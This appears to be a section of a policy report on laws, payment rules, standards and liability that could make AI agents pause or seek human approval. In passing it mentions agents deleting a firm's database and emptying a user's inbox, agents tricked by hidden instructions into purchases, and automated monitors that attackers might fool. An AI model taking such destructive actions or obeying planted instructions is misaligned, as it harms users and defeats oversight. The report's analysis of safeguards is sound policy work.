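Almost no law in force specifies how long an AI agent must wait or when it must ask for approval, but some older rules have a similar effect. In Europe, a bank usually has to get the customer's approval for an online payment, even if software filled in the order. In most American states, a shop whose website gives buyers no chance to correct a mistake may have to cancel the sale. The EU has also passed a law requiring that people be able to stop certain AI systems, but that requirement does not apply until December 2027.

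### A stop button with no waiting time

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first is AI for uses listed in an annex, such as screening job applicants. The second is AI in certain products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. According to an unofficial online copy of *Article 14*, the article as amended in 2026 applies to the first group from 2 December 2027 and to the second from 2 August 2028.

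Developers will have to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

The article sets no minimum delay. Nobody could have pressed a stop button in time to save PocketOS's database. A court might decide that people can't "effectively" oversee a system that acts faster than they can press the button, and the developer would then have to add a delay or a confirmation step. Nobody will know how courts interpret "effectively" until cases reach them, some time after 2027.

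One paragraph of the law requires confirmation when a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces. The organisation using the system can't act on a match until two competent people have each verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this for the police, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate. The exception may remove the second check where a mistake does the most harm, since a false match by the police can lead to an arrest.

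The article doesn't cover most of the agents in this report. The Act classifies systems largely by purpose, so an agent that ranks job applications is covered, while a coding agent that can delete a firm's customer records normally isn't. It is also unclear who would have to oversee a consumer's shopping agent: the person who set it up, the platform that runs it or the bank that makes the payment.

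### A confirmation that customers can't switch off

European payment law goes further. Its strong customer authentication rule requires people who pay online to prove who they are in at least two ways, using something they know (a password), something they have (a phone) or something they are (a fingerprint). In practice, the bank's app shows the amount and the payee and waits for the customer to approve.

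This works like an approval prompt, but neither the customer nor the agent's developer can turn it off, because the bank won't send the money without it. It is also harder to automate, since a script can answer "yes" to every prompt on a laptop but can't supply a fingerprint on the user's phone.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out exemptions to the rule. A payment provider can skip the check for an online payment of up to €30 if the customer's earlier payments since the last check total no more than €100 or number no more than five. It can also skip the check for payments to payees on the customer's trusted list and for repeated payments to the same payee. In those cases the customer goes through the check once, when setting up the arrangement. The European Commission (2018) considered the risk, the amount, whether the payment recurs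 and the channel used when choosing the exemptions.

Suppose somebody tricks an agent into buying €30 gift cards, and the bank uses the €100 test. The first four purchases go through because the earlier ones total €90 at most. At the fifth, the earlier ones total €120, so the bank asks the customer for approval. The customer has lost €120 instead of the whole balance, and someone who only occasionally makes small purchases rarely sees a prompt. The experiments on approval prompts pointed towards a similar design, with few stops and most of them before the riskier actions.

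The exemptions are also optional for the bank, which can still ask the customer to confirm a €5 purchase. It has to weigh the customer's annoyance against the fraud it might have to refund.

### When an agent does the paying

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that the EU has no separate rules for payments by agents, so strong customer authentication still applies. Another law firm, Ashurst, adds that this check is needed when the agent either starts a payment or sets up a mandate that lets a merchant collect payments later.

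With a mandate, the user approves purchases in advance. They might approve "groceries from these two shops, up to €80 a week" once, and the agent then buys without asking. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a technical standard for such purchases, records what the user has authorised in a digitally signed mandate. Mandates remove most confirmation prompts, but nobody checks the individual purchases any more. Osborne Clarke expects disputes over whether the user agreed to a particular payee, amount and time. It recommends limits on the size and frequency of payments, lists of permitted payees, and conditions that trigger a fresh check. *Agentic AI in Embedded Finance* (2026), from the Euro Banking Association, an industry body, similarly recommends "human in command" checkpoints for critical decisions.

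Some lawyers want the rule on strong customer authentication to change. Pinsent Masons argues that it was built for payments that people start and suits agents poorly when they make many purchases for one customer. In March 2026, Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, said it would consider whether agents' payments need new rules, which Payment Expert (2026) called its most concrete commitment on them so far. HM Treasury's *Modernising payment services regulation* also covered payments by agents. That consultation closed on 6 October 2026 and asked about authentication and liability, according to Buckingham Capital Consulting's *FCA regulatory priorities for payment firms 2026*.

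Britain is also moving parts of the authentication rule from fixed technical standards into the FCA's rules and guidance, as *Joint response from the Financial Conduct Authority and the Payment Systems Regulator* describes. The Treasury has proposed the same for other parts of payment law but would keep key consumer protections in legislation (Linklaters' *UK to future-proof payment services*). The FCA could then adapt the confirmation to agents much faster than Parliament could, but it could also weaken the confirmation faster if banks and developers complained about lost sales.

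A recent change to contactless card rules gives some idea of how banks respond when a regulator loosens a check. British cards had a limit of £100 a tap, and customers typically had to authenticate after spending £300 or tapping five times in a row. Since March 2026, banks with strong fraud controls have been able to set their own limits. FStech's *FCA moves to scrap contactless limit from early 2026* reports that the FCA expected most of them to keep the old limits for the foreseeable future. Banks still have to refund customers whose cards are stolen (Mondaq's *Banks to have greater flexibility when setting future contactless limits*), which gives them their own reason to be careful. The FCA based its expectation on what the industry told it, and what banks do over several years would be better evidence.

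The EU is keeping the check and adding to it. Under its new payment rules, banks will have to offer customers spending limits and ways to block payments, and a bank without proper fraud prevention will have to cover its customers' losses (European Parliament's *Payment services deal*). Sartor and Orban (2026), in *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, expected compliance to become mandatory in the first half of 2028. A bank-enforced limit would cap a shopping agent's spending in any permission mode. But banks only have to offer the limits, so customers who never set one may get no benefit.

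### The American right to undo a slip

The United States has a milder rule in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted. Section 10 covers mistakes, and Arizona's version (Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error*) is typical.

Suppose a customer wants 100 light bulbs and types 1,000 into a shop's automated ordering system. If the system gave the customer no chance to prevent or correct the error, the customer can cancel the order. The customer must tell the shop promptly, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have used or benefited from the goods. The shop can't remove this right in its terms and conditions.

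The law doesn't require a confirmation screen, but a shop without one takes on the risk of customers' slips. An ordinary screen is enough to avoid that risk. The shop also decides how the screen looks, which may be why a rule from 1999 still makes sense on websites that nobody had imagined then.

The section does less for people who use AI agents. It protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with somebody else's machine. If the customer's own agent orders 1,000 bulbs by mistake, that protection doesn't apply, because the agent made the error. Another part of the section might help if the shop and the customer had agreed on a way to catch errors. For example, if they had agreed that the customer would confirm every order above $500, and the shop shipped a $5,000 order without waiting for confirmation, the customer could probably cancel.

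Without such an agreement, the user will usually have to pay. Under section 14 of the same law, two machines can form a contract even if no person looked at it. *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, by the American law firm Proskauer, concludes that responsibility seems to fall on users by default. In its example, a user asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and the agent orders 101 two-packs. The user may have to pay the shop and then try to recover the money from the developer. Proskauer found that the terms of early agent devices disclaimed responsibility for what the products did.

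Users pay for an agent's mistaken purchases, which gives them a reason to keep a confirmation step before it buys anything. This gives developers much less reason to keep one. Proskauer expected most developers to require approval before a purchase, but warned that these protections "could start to wither away" as people want more speed.

### Guidance and promises

Governments in Asia have written more specifically about agents, mostly in guidance. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues) describes several of these documents. Singapore's framework for agents recommends that organisations decide when a person must approve an action. It lists high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and any limits the user has set. In China, a framework from the national cybersecurity standards committee calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click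 control" for highly autonomous systems. A group of major Chinese developers has also promised to alert users to critical operations as they happen, but an alert gives users time to object only if the agent then waits, which the promise does not cover.

The Singapore Consensus has more than 100 contributors, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and Summer Yue, whose inbox OpenClaw emptied. They agree that people should be able to pause, redirect or stop an agent, and reverse its actions, at any point. They also agree that the intervention should match the problem, escalating from slowing or pausing the agent to shutting it off, and that whoever controls the computer it runs on should be able to undo what it did.

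Bengio and colleagues accept that people can't approve every action in a long job, so they want approval at points chosen by the level of risk and whether the action can be reversed. They would let developers relax these stops only as an agent proves reliable. By that standard, Claude Code's move to auto mode is partly defensible, because Anthropic had test results before it changed the default. But Bengio and colleagues call their report a statement of research priorities, not a policy document, and they don't say how reliable an agent has to be or who decides, so a developer could drop nearly all its prompts and still claim to follow the report.

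OpenAI had proposed similar practices in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* in December 2023, well before most people had used an agent. The paper called for human approval of some actions and for agents that cannot block a user's attempt to shut them down. It also warned that competition could push companies to adopt agents before checking that they were reliable. OpenAI's later browsing agent, Operator, followed some of this advice. According to Bengio and colleagues, it asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some tasks.

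Technical standards could matter more than general principles because developers build directly on them. The 2025 versions of the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, state in the section on tools that a human "SHOULD" always be in the loop and able to refuse a tool call. In such standards, a capitalized "SHOULD" lets developers depart from the rule for a good reason, while "MUST" does not. The introduction states that the user's consent "must" be obtained before a tool runs, but the lower-case word has no formal force, and the introduction also states that the protocol can't enforce this. An agent that never asks can therefore still comply with the standard.

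The White House has also relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* describes commitments on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could in principle examine how a company's agents ask for permission, but none of the reported commitments is about making agents wait or ask for confirmation.

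Promises to keep delays in place are unlikely to hold when breaking them is profitable. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework that could slow the development of more powerful models. They wrote that no lab could hold back alone because of "intense competitive pressure" (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). An approval prompt costs a company far less than a delayed model, so the signatories might not say the same about prompts. But if they are right about the pressure, a norm that each company interprets for itself is unlikely to preserve a prompt that loses sales.

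### Five ways to keep a slowdown in place

Governments and businesses have at least five ways to keep a slowdown in place. These differ in who can get around them and in how much they slow harmless work.

| Instrument | Who can evade it | Cost to low-risk uses | Pressure it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory minimum: the law requires a stop before certain actions | People who run agents they can edit, and users who automate the answer | High if it covers every action, low if it covers only drastic ones | Competition between developers |
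| Protected default: the stop is on at the start of every session, and only the user can turn it off | Any user who makes the effort | A few seconds a session | Developers' temptation to ship without it |
| Liability: the developer or user pays for the harm | Firms with too little money to pay, and firms whose victims can't trace the agent | Almost none | Competition and external harm |
| Insurers' conditions: cover depends on certain safeguards | Anyone who goes without insurance | Low, because trivial losses don't interest insurers | Users' neglect of rare losses |
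| Limits set by the other side: a bank or website slows every agent | Agents that pass as people, and users who go to another shop | Can be high, because careful agents wait too | Annoyance, because the user has no switch |

If a law sets a minimum delay, which actions it covers matters more than how long the delay is. A one-minute delay before every action would add eight hours and 20 minutes a day for an agent that performs 500 actions daily. If the law covered only irreversible actions, and these made up 0.8% of the total, as Anthropic estimates for its API, the agent would wait four minutes a day. But someone has to decide which actions are irreversible. A developer making that decision would have a reason to keep the list short, and a deletion hidden in a script may not appear on any list.

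The law could also let developers choose between asking the user first, waiting, and keeping a copy that the user can restore. Railway's 48-hour grace period would then satisfy the law without slowing any agent down. But no such rule would reach everyone, because anyone can download an open-source agent such as OpenClaw and delete the lines that make it wait. Strong customer authentication is more robust because the bank enforces it on its own systems, which the customer can't change.

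A protected default would require every developer to ship its agent with the confirmation on, but users could still switch it off. No company could gain an edge by shipping without it. The law would also need to cover how developers invite people to leave the default. Otherwise a prompt with the answer "Yes, and switch to auto mode" could make the rule ineffective within a day. This option would most help people who never open the settings. It would do little to protect outsiders, since the heavy users whose agents take the most actions are probably the first to switch the confirmation off.

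Liability leaves the design to the companies, and in the simple game between two developers, a large enough expected penalty makes keeping the slowdown the better choice. But in an ordinary civil case, the victim has to show that the missing prompt more likely than not caused the harm, which may be difficult. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw, so a developer could argue that the user would probably have approved the command anyway. It would be much harder to argue that a user who had 48 hours to restore a deleted database would have chosen not to. Liability may therefore encourage grace periods more than prompts.

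Insurers would probably have the same preference. Suppose a firm has a 1% chance each year that an agent destroys data worth $500,000, so the insurer expects to pay $5,000 a year. If prompts stop 13.6% of these accidents, they save the insurer $680. If a grace period lets nine firms in ten recover the data, it saves $4,500, and the insurer could offer a large discount for it. These numbers are invented, except for the 13.6%. Insurers can also learn which safeguards work because they see thousands of customers.

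Insurers are still some way from being able to price agents' failures well, as Bengio and colleagues describe the methods for doing so as nascent. Insurance also mainly covers losses the customer would otherwise bear, so if the law doesn't make a firm pay for harm to outsiders, its insurer has no reason to care about that harm either.

The party on the other side of a transaction can slow an agent down without anyone's consent, as banks and web hosts already do. The makers of operating systems could too. According to Bengio and colleagues, Huawei's rules for its HarmonyOS system forbid agents from disabling the "back" key or the function that ends a program. The usual way around such limits is for the agent to pose as its owner. In the mid-2000s, the German payment company Sofort logged in to banks' websites with its customers' login details, and the banks couldn't easily treat it differently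 from the customers.

That dispute also shows how a company could abuse the power to slow agents down. The banks objected to Sofort on security grounds, but they also stood to lose business to it. A large online shop might likewise make outside agents wait ten minutes "for safety" while its own assistant bought at once. A rule that let websites slow agents down would probably have to require the same delay for all agents, including the website's own.

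### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

If no developer can keep its prompts while rivals drop theirs, developers could all agree to keep them, but competition law makes such an agreement risky. In the United States and the EU, rivals generally can't agree to limit competition between themselves, and developers compete partly on how fast their agents are.

An agreement among AI companies to slow their agents may violate antitrust law even if the motive is good. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competitive bidding. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would cut corners and endanger the public. The court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous, and held that a group of competitors couldn't decide this for their customers. AI companies would be making a similar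 argument if they agreed to make their agents wait a minute on the grounds that competition would otherwise make the companies reckless.

Some joint standards are legal. Companies routinely agree on technical standards, and courts often weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. A published standard for asking before irreversible deletions, which any company could adopt or exceed, would be much easier to defend than a private agreement that no company's agent would act in under a minute. Leaving the choice of method open and letting customers buy a faster agent would also help, though both would make the standard easier to avoid.

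A statute mostly avoids the problem, because companies that obey a law aren't making an agreement with each other. Developers who want to keep their prompts but fear being undercut therefore have a selfish reason to ask for regulation. Their motives can also be suspect, since an established company may like a rule that a new competitor would struggle to meet.

### The case against mandates

People often ignore the safeguards that the law would require. Wang and colleagues compare approval prompts to browser warnings about unsafe websites. Research found that users clicked through more than 90% of one common type of these warnings without reading them. Critics of Article 14 also doubt human oversight in general. The forum post *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* argues that there is no evidence that such oversight works. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on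 human oversight needs* warns that too many people treat it as a panacea and stop worrying once a human is looking.

A legal duty to show prompts could even make this worse. A company that must show a prompt before every deletion can prove that it did, and then blame the user who clicked "yes". There is some evidence that prompts can work, though. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people approved far fewer forbidden actions when the prompt gave them better information. These results are stronger evidence against a rule that just requires a prompt than against one that requires a clear prompt before a few drastic actions.

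A mandate can also lock in a poor design. If a legislature had written a rule for coding agents in 2025, it might well have required approval of each command, because that was how the leading products worked. Developers would now have to keep prompts that they know people don't read. The European payment standards date from 2018 and were written for a person at the keyboard, which is why lawyers and regulators are arguing about them now. Lawmakers can avoid this problem by specifying what a safeguard must achieve but not how. For example, the test in Section 10 of the American law is only whether the customer had a chance to correct the error.

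The most serious objection to requiring human approval by law is that automated review may be better. In Anthropic's test, it caught far more dangerous commands than people did, so such a law would have protected users less. Wang and colleagues dispute that a model can take over review completely, and one test with plainly dangerous commands can't resolve their concerns. An attacker who can fool the agent with hidden instructions may also be able to fool the model that checks it. The checker also has to infer what the user wants from a vague request that leaves out some of the relevant facts. For example, it can't determine that a folder called "old" holds the only copy of somebody's accounts unless the user has mentioned it.

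All 21 products that Wang and colleagues examined in April 2026 kept a person involved in some way. They took this as a sign that companies had learned from experience not to rely on a model alone. That argument is somewhat weaker now that automated review is the default in Claude Code, although users and administrators still set its limits.

A law could require results without specifying whether people or models must check an agent's actions. A developer might have to show an independent tester that its agent's check stops most planted harmful actions, and that users can reverse common kinds of damage for a day or two. Automated review would meet the first requirement more easily than confirmation prompts do, and the second would still help when the checker is wrong. The test cases would have to be secret and change regularly, or developers would train their checkers to pass them. The law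 would also need a regulator with enough technical staff to administer it, and no government has yet set one up for agents' confirmations.
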